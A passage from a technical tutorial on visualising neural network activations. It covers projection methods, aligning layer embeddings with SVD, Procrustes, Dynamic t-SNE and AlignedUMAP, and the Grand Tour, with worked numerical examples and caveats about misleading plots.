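| What are the largest differences between inputs, and which neurons account for them? | PCA | Large distances and the weights of each axis | Points that overlap may be far apart in the activations |
| Is an input between two classes? | A linear projection of the classifier's scores, with a fixed position for each class | Position between the classes | Different confusions can overlap |
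| Did a layer change between two training epochs? | One linear projection, reused for both epochs | The size and direction of each movement | Changes outside the chosen directions stay hidden |
| Which small groups of similar inputs does a layer form? | t-SNE in two dimensions | Near neighbours | Cluster sizes and gaps mean little |
| What are the broader groups in a large layer? | UMAP in two dimensions, or in about 15 with several views | Near neighbours and membership of groups | Apparent clusters in noise, especially with few neighbours |
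| Do the inputs form a gradual progression? | PCA, with PHATE as a cross-check | The order of points along a path | The path may need more than two dimensions |
| Where do new inputs fall among existing ones? | PCA, or parametric UMAP if PCA keeps too little | The new points' nearest neighbours | Unfamiliar inputs may land in arbitrary places |

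## Aligning layers so that the same example can be followed

After projection, each layer has its own embedding. If a researcher animates one embedding into the next, nearly every point will move. Some of that movement reflects a change in the representation, and some only reflects where the software happened to place the points. Alignment removes as much of the accidental movement as possible.

### Why separate embeddings don't line up

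The losses of t-SNE and UMAP depend only on the distances between points in the picture, so rotating, flipping or shifting the whole picture leaves the loss unchanged. Which version appears depends on the starting positions and random draws. PCA has a milder form of this problem. Software can return a principal component or its opposite, so four inputs at 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0 could equally come out at −2.83, 2.83, 0 and 0. When two components account for nearly the same variance, a small change in the activations can also swap their order.

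Nonlinear embeddings can differ in ways that no rotation or reflection can undo. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *2-MAP* that a layer's clusters can often be arranged in several equally good ways. For example, one run may place the dogs between the cats and the birds, while another may place the cats in the middle.

The activations themselves can mislead in the same way, before any fitting. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* gives the example of two neurons whose weights only negate the two values they receive, so that an input at (3, 1) moves to (−3, −1). The obvious way to animate this is to move each point in a straight line from its old position x₀ to its new position x₁ = −x₀:

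x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁ = (1 − 2t) x₀

At t = 0.5 the factor is zero, so every input passes through the origin at the same moment. A viewer sees the whole representation collapse to a dot and grow again upside down. But negating both values is only a half turn, which leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. Smaller turns shrink the picture less. In a straight-line animation, a turn by an angle θ shrinks it to cos(θ/2) of its size at the halfway point, which is 71% for a quarter turn.

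### Singular value decomposition of the weights

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger solve this for two layers with a linear connection. Let W be the weight matrix between them, so that an activation vector x in the first layer produces the sums xW in the second, leaving out the bias. The singular value decomposition splits W into a rotation, a scaling along each axis and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

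xW = x U Σ Vᵀ

The Grand Tour rotates the points through every orientation, so to a viewer x is equivalent to xU, and xUΣVᵀ is equivalent to xUΣ. The animation therefore only has to go from xU to xUΣ, which multiplies each coordinate by the corresponding singular value.

1. Compute the decomposition of W.
2. Multiply the first layer's activations by U and draw the result.
3. Multiply the second layer's sums by V, which gives XUΣ.
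4. Animate between the two by changing each coordinate's factor gradually from 1 to its singular value.

Suppose W has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). An input at (1, 1) then produces the sums −1 and 2, and a straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, 2) would mix a quarter turn with a stretch. Here U is the identity and the singular values are 2 and 1, so the aligned picture shows only the stretch, from (1, 1) to (2, 1). A ReLU then replaces the −1 with zero, which moves the input from (2, 1) to (2, 0) in the aligned coordinates, so the effect of the nonlinearity remains visible. In the negation example, both singular values are 1, so nothing moves.

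A bias doesn't affect the method, because it shifts all the points by the same amount. The researcher needs the sums from before the nonlinearity. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of the image, is neither linear nor a function of one neuron at a time, so the decomposition doesn't apply to it.

Convolutional layers are linear, but their matrices are huge. A convolution that turns a 32 × 32 grid with 32 channels into another of the same size has 32,768 inputs and as many outputs, so its full matrix has about 1.07 billion entries, mostly zeros. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger wrote such matrices out in full for their small networks, and noted a faster way to decompose convolutions. They left networks with branches or skip connections to further research. The method also can't align two different networks, because no weights connect them.

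### Orthogonal Procrustes

Li and Scheidegger needed to align UMAP embeddings, which no weight matrix connects, so they used the positions of the points instead. Let Y be the embedding on the screen and X the embedding of the layer to show next, both with n rows and p columns. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The condition limits Q to rotations and reflections, so the distances among the points of X stay as they were.

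The solution takes a few lines. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

because a rotation doesn't change the size of X. (The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.) The first two terms are fixed, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Decompose XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. Then YᵀX = VΣUᵀ, and

tr(YᵀXQ) = tr(VΣUᵀQ) = tr(ΣUᵀQV) = Σ_i σ_i z_ii

where the σ_i are the singular values and the z_ii are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every z_ii equals 1, which makes Z the identity and gives

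Q = UVᵀ

As an example, take four inputs with these positions in two embeddings:

| Input | Y | X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The matrix XᵀY has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). Its singular values are 8, with directions u₁ = (0, 1) and v₁ = (1, 0), and 2, with directions u₂ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, −1). Adding u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ gives Q, a quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Q moves input 1 from (0, 2) to (2, 0) and input 3 from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and XQ equals Y exactly. The squared distance between the embeddings falls from 20 to 10 + 10 − 2 × (8 + 2) = 0.

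It is best to subtract the column means from both embeddings before computing Q, because a rotation about the origin can't undo a shift. Both embeddings also need the same number of columns, so the researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. If the two probe sets only partly overlap, the researcher can compute Q from the shared inputs and apply it to every row of X.

The calculation is fast because the embeddings are small. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, p, so directly aligning the activations of a layer with 40,768 values per image would take roughly 20 billion times as much computation as aligning 15-dimensional embeddings. The same calculation also gives a similarity score for the two layers.

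To switch layers on the screen, Li and Scheidegger move each point in a straight line between the aligned embeddings:

X(s) = (1 − s) Y + s XQ

At s = 0 the points show one layer, and at s = 1 they show the other. The frames in between only help the viewer follow each point, and don't correspond to any state of the network. If the point for a photograph of a fish passes through the cluster of dogs at s = 0.5, this doesn't mean that the network treated the fish as a dog.

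Procrustes applies one rotation to all the points, so it can't correct a rearrangement. Suppose one UMAP run places three clusters A, B and C at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, and a second run on the same activations places B at −1, A at 0 and C at 1. The best Q leaves the second embedding unchanged, so A and B appear to swap places even though the network hasn't changed. Fitting the same layer twice with different random seeds and aligning the results shows how much of this movement to expect. Movement between layers means little unless it clearly exceeds that amount.

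A large real change in one group can also disturb the alignment of the others. Q minimises the total squared distance, so if a big group far from the centre moves, Q partly offsets that movement, and groups that stayed in place seem to drift the other way.

Procrustes and the decomposition of the weights often give the same alignment for layers with a linear connection. If Y = XW, then XᵀY = XᵀXW. When the activations X vary equally in all directions, XᵀX is a multiple of the identity, so XᵀY and W have the same singular vectors U and V. If they vary mostly in a few directions, the results can differ, because Procrustes also takes the spread of the inputs into account.

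### When a rotation matters

Both methods hide rotations. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger justify this by claiming that rotations in a network's linear steps are much less important than scalings and nonlinearities, but they don't test the claim.

There is a good argument for using rotations to align ordinary layers. If a layer's activations X were rotated to XQ, the next layer could compensate by changing its weights from W to QᵀW, since (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW. The rotation also preserves the distances between the inputs' activations, so it loses no information about the inputs.

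But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so which values it sets to zero depends on the orientation of the points. An input with sums of 1 and 1 passes through unchanged. After a half turn, its sums are −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The alignment hides the turn that causes this, but with the decomposition of the weights, the viewer still sees the effect one step later, when the ReLU moves the points.

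The argument is much weaker for a transformer's residual stream, where all blocks read from and write to the same coordinates. Suppose two inputs are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) in some plane of the stream, and a later block reads only the second coordinate, so it receives 0 for both. If an earlier block moves the inputs to (0, 3) and (0, −3), the later block receives 3 and −3 instead. The move is a quarter turn, so Procrustes alignment removes it entirely and the pictures from before and after look identical.

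A researcher can check how much an alignment hides by computing the squared distance between two blocks' activations with and without Q. In the four-point example, the distance is 20 without Q and 0 with it, so the alignment hides the whole change. If the two distances are close, it hides little. With thousands of columns, Q has enough freedom to match even unrelated data, so the researcher should fit Q on one half of the probe set and compare the distances on the other. The researcher can also train a linear classifier on the earlier block and apply it unchanged to the later one. If its accuracy drops but recovers once Q rotates the later activations back, the rotation mattered to anything that depends on fixed directions.

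### A shared starting layout

t-SNE and UMAP both start from some layout and improve it step by step, so giving every layer the same start is a simple way to keep the results similar. Rauber and colleagues ran t-SNE on the first hidden layer from a random start and used the finished layout as the starting point for every layer.

They had considered two alternatives. One was to fit each layer separately and then register the plots by moving one point cloud onto the other, as Procrustes does. They rejected it because a small change in the data often makes t-SNE place whole clusters differently, and registration can't undo that. The other was chained initialisation, in which each layer starts from the finished layout of the layer before. When they tried it, later layers started from a layout that earlier runs had already improved, so the sequence partly showed the progress of t-SNE.

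Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, demonstrated the problem with chained initialisation using 100 identical copies of one activation matrix, which held 512 values for each of 2,000 digit images. Because the copies were identical, the correct result was 100 identical pictures. With chained initialisation and 1,000 steps per copy, the layout changed considerably between the 1st and 50th pictures and was still changing slowly between the 50th and 100th. Anyone who took the copies for training epochs would have mistaken these changes for learning.

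Starting every layer's run from the same layout avoids that, but the layout has to be informative. When Rauber, Falcão and Telea gave every time step the same random start, clusters still jumped from one picture to the next.

Points can drift from their starting positions, but those positions can also influence the final layout too much. In t-SNE, for the same mismatch between original and projected similarities, two points 20 units apart attract each other only a tenth as strongly as two points one unit apart. If the first layer's layout puts two groups at opposite ends and a later layer brings them together, the later picture may still show them apart. A cluster that looks stable across layers may therefore be left over from the first layer's layout. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, also object that this method is prone to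 alignment and performance problems.

### One projection for all layers

If the layers share their coordinates, a researcher can skip alignment by stacking the activation matrices into one table and fitting a single projection to it. With 2,000 inputs and 12 layers, the table has 24,000 rows, and each input appears as 12 points, one per layer, that a line can connect.

To share a single projection, layers need matching columns as well as equal width. Rauber and colleagues used the shared start for a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, because the neurons in one layer did not correspond to those in the next. They used a single projection to compare one layer at several stages of training, since its neurons stay the same. Projecting 2,000 images of digits at six epochs between 0 and 100 gave 12,000 points. t-SNE placed the early epochs near the centre of the plot, although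 its input did not include the epoch of each point.

A residual stream also meets the condition. In a single PCA plot of all its layers, the line segment between an example's points at consecutive layers is the projection of what the block between them added. This holds only if the researcher subtracts one common mean from all layers, because subtracting each layer's own mean removes the part of the movement that all inputs share.

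That shared part can dominate the plot. Suppose that along some direction, the means of two layers are 20 apart and the points within each layer have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the layers then accounts for about 99% of the variance in that direction, and PCA's first axis will show which layer a point belongs to. Centring each layer separately or scaling all vectors to unit length reduces the problem, but each discards some real movement.

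A large gap between layers is worse for UMAP. If all 15 nearest neighbours of every point come from its own layer, the graph has no links between layers. Each layer then becomes a separate group of points in a mostly arbitrary position, so fitting UMAP to all the layers together does not align them. A researcher can detect this by counting how many of the nearest neighbours come from other layers.

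Rauber, Falcão and Telea rejected the single projection for most purposes. Standard t-SNE compares every pair of points, so fitting 12 layers together takes 12 times as long as fitting them one by one, though faster versions have since weakened this objection. Rauber and colleagues also found the combined plot cluttered. Hiding all but one layer doesn't help much, because viewers may mistake the empty areas left by the other layers' points for gaps between clusters.

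### Fitting the layers jointly

The remaining approach is to fit all the embeddings together, with a penalty on how far each input moves between embeddings. The only data needed from each layer are the distances between inputs within that layer, so the layers can have different widths and unrelated neurons.

Dynamic t-SNE, which Rauber, Falcão and Telea introduced, adds up the t-SNE losses C[t] of all steps t and includes a penalty:

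C = Σ_t C[t] + (λ / 2n) Σ_i Σ_t ‖y_i[t] − y_i[t+1]‖²

Here y_i[t] is the position of input i at step t, which can be a layer or an epoch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the steps are independent. At higher values, each update also pulls the point towards the midpoint between its positions at the previous and next steps.

One test of the method used artificial data with a known answer. Ten clusters of 200 points in 100 dimensions shrank as each point moved 10% of the remaining distance to its cluster's centre at each step. With λ = 0, the clusters changed places from picture to picture after they had become clearly separate. With λ = 0.1, they stayed in place and became more compact, as the data did. On real activations from a digit classifier's last hidden layer over 100 epochs, λ = 0.1 also produced smooth transitions instead of the jumps seen with λ = 0.

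Because the penalty squares the distance, one jump of 10 units adds 100 to the sum, while ten moves of 1 unit add only 10. If a layer abruptly separates two classes, Dynamic t-SNE can therefore reduce its loss by starting the separation a few layers early and finishing it late. The researchers noticed a related effect, in which clear separation in later pictures can induce better separation in earlier ones. These plots are therefore poor evidence for the exact layer at which a change happened.

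Liu and colleagues' method, 2-MAP, does the same for two UMAP embeddings A and B:

C = C_A + C_B + α Σ_i ‖y_i^A − y_i^B‖

They also give a rule for choosing the weight α. The software runs ordinary UMAP ten times from random starts and records the mean and standard deviation of the loss. It then fits the aligned version with α = 0.1, and divides α by ten and refits until the loss is less than one standard deviation above the mean. The loss used in this comparison excludes pairs of points that aren't linked in the neighbour graph, because UMAP can always lower that part of the loss by pushing unconnected clusters further apart.

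Liu and colleagues used 2-MAP to compare the last two layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier they had trained on photographs of cars. The training images aligned well. In a few places, two car models with almost identical tail lights nearly merged in the first of these layers and were clearly separate in the second. For the validation images, the two layers were so different that the rule reduced α until the projections were effectively unaligned. For longer sequences, they offer thruMAP, which aligns each new projection to the finished one before it. They note that this doesn't guarantee the best alignment of the whole sequence.

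AlignedUMAP is the most convenient version because it comes with the standard UMAP software. According to umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*, it generally aligns better than Procrustes or a shared start. The user supplies a list of matrices and, for each consecutive pair, a table that matches their rows. With a fixed probe set, each row matches the same row in the next matrix. `alignment_regularisation` sets the strength of the penalty, and `alignment_window_size` sets how many embeddings before and after each one the penalty covers. A user can add another matrix later without refitting the rest, but the result is somewhat worse because the earlier embeddings don't adjust to it.

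*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a browser tool, built on AlignedUMAP, that shows a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10. The tool aligns each block of the network with itself across epochs, but not with other blocks. To follow an image between blocks, the user points at it in one plot and the tool highlights it in the others. Linked highlighting works without alignment and is often enough for a few examples, though it doesn't show whether a whole group has moved.

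Two other methods change what the fitting preserves. Cantareira and colleagues objected that Dynamic t-SNE inherits the unreliable distances between clusters of ordinary t-SNE. They used a method whose loss for each layer is

λ · (error in the distances) + (1 − λ) · (misalignment)

In this formula a larger λ means weaker alignment, the reverse of Dynamic t-SNE. Joint t-SNE keeps the t-SNE loss but applies the alignment constraint selectively. It compares the pattern of links around each point in the two datasets and, where the patterns are similar, tries to preserve the direction and length of the lines between neighbouring points. Points whose neighbourhoods differ are freer to move.

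### When the penalty hides a real change

A simplified calculation shows what a penalty does to a real movement. Suppose that an input fits best at position 0 in one layer and at 10 in the next, and that the loss in each layer grows with the square of the distance from the best position. With a penalty of weight μ on the squared movement, the total is

y₁² + (y₂ − 10)² + μ (y₂ − y₁)²

and the lowest value occurs when the movement y₂ − y₁ equals 10 / (1 + 2μ). At μ = 0 the picture shows the full 10 units. At μ = 0.5 it shows 5, with the input at 2.5 and 7.5, so both layers now show it in the wrong place. At μ = 4.5 only one unit of movement is left, and a viewer would conclude that the input hardly changed.

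Liu and colleagues tested an extreme case by aligning two unrelated datasets: four separate clusters in 100 dimensions and a random walk, which is a single long path. At α = 0.01, the two pictures looked alike and neither was accurate. Their rule for choosing α accepted only values below about one millionth, at which each picture kept its own shape. However, the rule can miss errors that affect only a few inputs, because it is based on the total loss. If the penalty misplaces 50 inputs out of 50,000, the total barely changes, and those 50 may be the ones the researcher wanted to follow.

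Researchers can detect such errors by varying the penalty. Rauber, Falcão and Telea recommend comparing λ = 0 with a low value first. For a fuller check, the researcher fits the embeddings at several strengths, each ten times the last, and records how far each group of interest moves between layers, along with its neighbour recall in each layer (the share of nearest neighbours in the activations that are still nearest neighbours in the picture). If a group's movement disappears at a weak penalty and its recall stays the same, the movement was probably an accident of the layout. If the movement shrinks only as the recall falls, the penalty is probably hiding a real change, and the researcher should go back to a weaker one.

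Two control runs help calibrate the result. In the first, the researcher aligns a layer with an exact copy of itself. Nothing should move, so any movement comes from the fitting. In the second, the researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix so that each input is matched with a random other input. Any agreement between the two pictures then comes from the penalty, and if the shuffled pair looks nearly as well aligned as the real one, the penalty is too strong. For a more thorough test, *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (Vernier, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) provides a public benchmark with ten datasets and twelve quality measures.

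## Viewing more than two dimensions with the Grand Tour

After alignment, the embeddings of different layers share an orientation, but each input still has 15 coordinates, too many to plot directly on a flat screen. The Grand Tour animates the points by rotating them smoothly in all 15 dimensions and drawing a flat projection at each moment, much as a film of a spinning object shows its solid shape.

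Asimov described the method in *The Grand Tour* (1983), a report from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center that became a journal article in 1985. A program at the center had rotated clouds of data points on a screen since the early 1970s. Asimov added a path that eventually comes close to every possible view. According to *The Grand Tour via Geodesic Interpolation of 2-frames* (Asimov and Buja, 1994), one inspiration was the way people walk around an abstract sculpture in a museum to understand its shape.

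### Rotating the points and drawing two coordinates

Let X be an embedding with one row per input and p columns, centred on the origin. Li and Scheidegger write the tour as a sequence of p × p rotation matrices GT_t that changes smoothly with the time t. The screen position of input i is

(x_i(t), y_i(t)) = the first two entries of X_i · GT_t

For example, an input at (3, 0, 4) in a three-dimensional embedding first appears on the screen at (3, 0), and the third coordinate isn't shown. The Grand Tour then rotates all the inputs together. If it turns the third axis towards the first by an angle θ, this input's horizontal position becomes 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ. This is 4.95 at 45° and 4 at 90°, where the third coordinate has replaced the first.

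The picture depends only on the first two columns of GT_t, which are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane the viewer sees.

Asimov's definition requires a Grand Tour to eventually come close to every possible view. For any plane and any angle, however small, the tour must at some point show a plane within that angle of the first. It may never show the exact plane, and the definition sets no time limit.

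### The torus method and interpolation

Asimov's torus method builds the rotation from simple turns, each in the plane of two coordinate axes.

1. List all pairs of axes. There are p(p − 1)/2 of them, or 105 for p = 15.
2. Give each pair a constant speed, such as the square root of a different prime number.
3. At time t, turn each pair by its speed times t, and multiply the turns together to get GT_t.
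4. Draw the first two coordinates of the rotated points.

The speeds must have no whole-number relation to one another. If two angles change at speeds 1 and 2, the path returns to its start once the slower angle completes a full circle, and then repeats. At speeds 1 and √2, it never repeats and comes arbitrarily close to every combination of the two angles. Asimov proved that 2p − 3 turns are enough to reach every plane, which reduces the number from 105 to 27.

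A researcher can replay a torus tour exactly, because the program can calculate each view directly from the time t. But the tour doesn't visit all regions of the space of possible views equally often. Asimov considered minor unevenness acceptable for human viewers, though not for a computer gathering statistics over many views.

Asimov and Buja's later method chooses a series of target planes and moves smoothly from one to the next. To compare the current plane with the target, the program puts the two directions that span each plane into a p × 2 matrix, F_a for the current plane and F_z for the target. The singular values of F_aᵀF_z are the cosines of two *principal angles*, which measure how far apart the planes are.

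Suppose the screen shows axes 1 and 2 and the target view shows axes 1 and 3. The principal angles are 0° and 90°, so the horizontal direction stays fixed and the vertical one turns from axis 2 to axis 3. Halfway through the turn, the vertical direction is 0.71 times axis 2 plus 0.71 times axis 3. Averaging the two views directly would briefly squash the picture, as a straight-line animation between unaligned layers does.

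Lee, Cook and colleagues explain in *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* (2021) that this kind of interpolation also stops the picture from spinning on the screen. However, the motion changes direction abruptly at each target. The software *dtour* avoids this by running a smooth curve through all the targets, and at every step it makes the projection directions perpendicular and of length 1 again. *Frame to frame interpolation for high-dimensional data visualisation using the woylier package* (2023) covers interpolation to an exact pair of directions instead of a plane, which is useful when the picture's orientation on the screen matters.

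### How much a viewer can see

Choosing a first direction in p dimensions takes p − 1 numbers, and choosing a second one perpendicular to it takes p − 2. Rotating the picture on the screen doesn't change the plane, so specifying the plane takes one number fewer than the total. The planes therefore form a space of 2(p − 2) dimensions. This space has two dimensions for p = 3, which correspond to walking around an object and looking at it from higher or lower, and 26 for p = 15.

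Asimov calculated how many views it takes to cover this space. He measured the distance between two planes by the larger principal angle, θ₂. To have a view within an angle ε of every plane, a tour needs at least

1 / Pr(θ₂ < ε)

views, where Pr is the probability for a randomly chosen plane. For p of at least 4, the two principal angles have the joint density

(p − 2)(p − 3) (sin θ₁ sin θ₂)^(p−4) (sin² θ₂ − sin² θ₁), with 0 ≤ θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ 90°

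For ε = 45°, which is a loose standard, the minimum is 10 views in four dimensions and about 290 in eight. In 15 dimensions, the formula gives about 67,000 views, which would take almost 19 hours at one view per second. At 30°, the minimum for 15 dimensions rises to about 750 million views, or 24 years. A real tour needs more views because neighbouring ones overlap.

Viewers rarely need to see every projection, because a large gap between two groups is visible from many directions. But failing to see a pattern during five minutes of a 15-dimensional tour doesn't show that the pattern is absent.

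A typical view also shows only a small part of the distance between two points. The squared distance is a sum over p perpendicular directions, and a random view includes two of them, so on average it keeps 2/p of the total. For p = 15, that is 13% of the squared distance, which corresponds to about 37% of the distance. Suppose two round clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 units apart. They are clearly separate in the best view, but in a typical view they overlap, because their centres are only about 2.2 units apart and each cluster is as wide as before.

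Random views of many dimensions tend to look like one central blob, because each screen coordinate is a weighted sum of all 15 embedding coordinates and the contributions partly cancel. Lee and colleagues call this *piling*. They cite a 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman that most views look roughly like a bell curve, with the points more concentrated near the centre as the number of dimensions grows.

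A two-dimensional projection can make a hollow sphere look dense in the middle. If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, 87% of them appear more than half a radius from the centre of the screen, and the outline is easy to see. In 15 dimensions, only 15% do, so the viewer sees most of the points near the centre even though the sphere is hollow.

Starting with a PCA of the embedding helps, because the first two components always keep at least 2/p of the variance and usually much more. Another remedy is the *sage* display, which moves points outwards from the centre of the screen. Lee and colleagues show it on an artificial pollen dataset, where the ordinary projection looks like a blob and a stronger sage setting reveals the word "EUREKA". However, distances on the screen no longer match distances in the projection.

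A *slice tour* highlights the points close to the current plane and fades the rest, so it can reveal hollow shapes and small structures near the centre. It needs a lot of data in high dimensions. With 50,000 points on the 15-dimensional sphere, a slice of everything within half a radius of the plane would contain about six points on average. Slices are more practical after reducing the data to four or five dimensions.

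### Guided and manual tours

A *guided tour* searches for informative views. The researcher chooses an index, a formula that scores each view, for example by how well it separates the classes or how empty its centre is. The program moves towards views with higher scores. Lee and colleagues also describe the *little tour*, which goes through the original axes, and the *local tour*, which rocks back and forth around one view.

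A guided tour can stop at a view that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Asimov suggested taking many starting planes from a Grand Tour, running the search from each and comparing the results. Searching so many views can also find patterns that are due to chance, which is a harder problem. If 16 points in general position in 15 dimensions are randomly labelled as two groups, some projection will still separate the groups perfectly. The danger is smaller with thousands of inputs, but it remains for rare classes. A simple check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search. If the shuffled labels separate almost as well, the original view is not evidence of real groups.

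In a *manual tour*, the user changes how much one variable contributes to the view. When Lee and colleagues rotated one variable out of a view of penguin measurements, two clusters merged, so the variable was important for telling the two groups apart. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) extends this control to slices and applies it to the boundaries between classes in a classifier.

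### Dragging class handles in the softmax layer

Manual control is especially useful at the last layer of a classifier, where each axis corresponds to one class. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger project the softmax scores linearly and mark each class's position with a *handle*. Each image appears at the average of the handles, weighted by its scores.

The user can drag a handle to change the view, but not every arrangement of the handles is a valid projection. The horizontal positions of all the handles form one direction in the layer's space, and the vertical positions form another. These two directions must be perpendicular and each have length 1. After each drag, the program finds a valid arrangement near the one the user asked for.

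For example, suppose three handles are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the user drags the third to (1, 0). The horizontal positions are now 1, 0 and 1, which form a vector of length 1.41. Dividing by that length moves the first and third handles to (0.71, 0), so the dragged handle stops short of the cursor and the first handle moves towards the centre. The squared distances of the handles from the centre always add up to 2. With ten classes, the user has enough room to arrange the handles. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the typical handle is only 0.045 from the centre, and dragging single handles is impractical.

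Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used handles to find the triangle of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in their classifier for Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing photographs. The largest equilateral triangle that three handles can form has corners 0.82 from the centre, with the other seven handles all at the centre:

| Scores | Position in the view |
|---|---|
| Sneaker 1 | (0, 0.82) |
| Sandal 1 | (−0.71, −0.41) |
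| Ankle boot 1 | (0.71, −0.41) |
| Sneaker 0.5, sandal 0.5 | (−0.35, 0.20) |
| One third each | (0, 0) |

Many images were near the edge between sandals and sneakers or the edge between sneakers and ankle boots, but few were between sandals and ankle boots. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts, by contrast, filled the inside of their triangle as well as its edges, which indicates that the network often divided its score among all three. A similar view of a CIFAR-10 classifier showed cats mixed with dogs, and airplanes mixed with ships, but the pattern was less clear because that network made many more mistakes.

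Points on an outer edge are easier to interpret than points inside. If all the other handles are on one side of the line through two classes' handles, an image can only land on that line if those two classes share the whole score. A position in the middle is ambiguous. In the view above, an image that the network classifies as a dress with high confidence lands at (0, 0), and so do images split among the three shoe classes. Dragging the dress handle away separates them, because the dress moves with its handle while the other images stay at the average of the three shoe handles.

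The Grand Tour can run through the softmax layer on its own if nobody knows in advance which classes to look at. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger did this for three networks of similar design. The handwritten digits were close to the ten corners, while many clothing and CIFAR-10 images were further inside.

### Dragging a group of points

The axes of a UMAP embedding have no such meaning, so Li and Scheidegger let the user drag the points instead of the axes. When the user selects a group, such as a cluster of dogs, and drags it, the whole embedding rotates to follow.

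One way to calculate the rotation is to use the group's mean position as a handle. Suppose the mean is at (3, 0, 4), which appears on screen at (3, 0), and the user drags it to (4, 0). A rotation can't change the mean's distance from the origin, which is 5, so the hidden coordinate has to become 3. The program therefore rotates all the points by about 16° in the plane that contains the origin, (3, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 3). The user can't drag the mean more than 5 units from the centre, because no view of the embedding shows it there.

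The user can quickly test whether two groups that overlap on the screen are really close by dragging one of them aside. If the groups separate, they overlapped only in that projection, but if they stay together however the user rotates the embedding, they are close in the embedding itself.

### What a tour adds to a 15-dimensional UMAP embedding

A single view in the tour, like a PCA plot, can shorten the distance between two points but not lengthen it, and some views show the full distance. Over time, the tour therefore shows the 15-dimensional arrangement without adding distortion of its own, whereas a fixed pair of coordinates can hide the same gap permanently.

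The tour can't restore anything UMAP discarded. If UMAP gives two different inputs the same 15 coordinates, they coincide in every frame. If UMAP splits one continuous group in two, the tour shows the gap from many angles, and it looks like a real feature of the layer. A longer or better guided tour doesn't help with either error. Finding them requires comparing the UMAP coordinates with the activations.

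### Checking a nonlinear layout with a tour

A tour can contribute to that comparison if it runs on the activations, or on enough of their principal components, beside the t-SNE or UMAP plot. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with ten-dimensional data in *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020). A t-SNE plot showed six well-separated round clusters. In the tour, two clusters were large and far from the others, and three were tiny and very close together, but a viewer could easily have missed those three without the t-SNE plot. The paper also presents *liminal*, software that shows the two displays side by side. Selecting points in one highlights them in the other.

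*dtour* compares a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains with a tour of the first eight principal components. One cell type stayed in a single cluster throughout the tour but formed two distant clusters in the UMAP plot. The paper argues that structure found in UMAP but not in the tour must come from the nonlinear embedding.

That conclusion is too strong, because their tour only moves between successive pairs of components. Suppose two clusters with a standard deviation of 1 differ by 1.5 units along each of the eight components. Their centres are clearly separated in all eight dimensions, at 4.2 units apart, but only 2.1 units apart in any pair of components, so the clusters overlap there. A guided tour that tries to separate the two UMAP clusters would be a fairer test.

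Another of their examples has a similar weakness. In a layout of 70,000 Fashion-MNIST images, they found a tight cluster of 96 images among the shirts and dresses. They call the cluster an artefact because it spread out when they reduced the repulsion between points. But all 96 images show short trousers, so the layout had grouped images that are alike. The experiment casts doubt only on how compact and isolated the group is.

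A more systematic approach draws the layout inside the original data. Gamage, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Lying to Me*, do this in four steps:

1. Divide the two-dimensional layout into hexagons.
2. For each hexagon, average the original data vectors of the points in it.
3. Connect the averages of neighbouring hexagons with lines, which produces a net in the original space.
4. Show the net and the data together in a tour.

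If the layout is accurate, the net follows the data closely. They also calculate an error, the root mean square distance between each point and the average for its hexagon:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − c_h(i)‖² )

where c_h(i) is the average for the hexagon that contains point i. The error usually falls as the hexagons get smaller, and it reaches zero when every point has its own, so layouts are only comparable at the same hexagon size.

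They applied the method to eight layouts of gene activity in 2,622 blood cells. A published UMAP layout showed three widely separated clusters. The tour also suggested three clusters, but with little space between them, and a t-SNE layout with smaller gaps had a lower error. The test used nine principal components, so it could not detect differences that PCA had already removed. The judgement that the clusters nearly touch also came partly from looking at projections, in which points pile up and make gaps look smaller.

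In images of the handwritten digit 1, t-SNE placed a small group of points in a tight clump, but the tour showed the same images thinly scattered inside the curve of the main group. When Gamage and colleagues simulated five round clusters in four dimensions, the nets for t-SNE and UMAP crumpled to fill each cluster, while the net for PaCMAP stayed flat. They don't know why. All three methods found the five clusters, so PaCMAP can still help check which groups exist in a set of activations, but the arrangement of points inside a PaCMAP cluster deserves less trust.

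### How well people read tours

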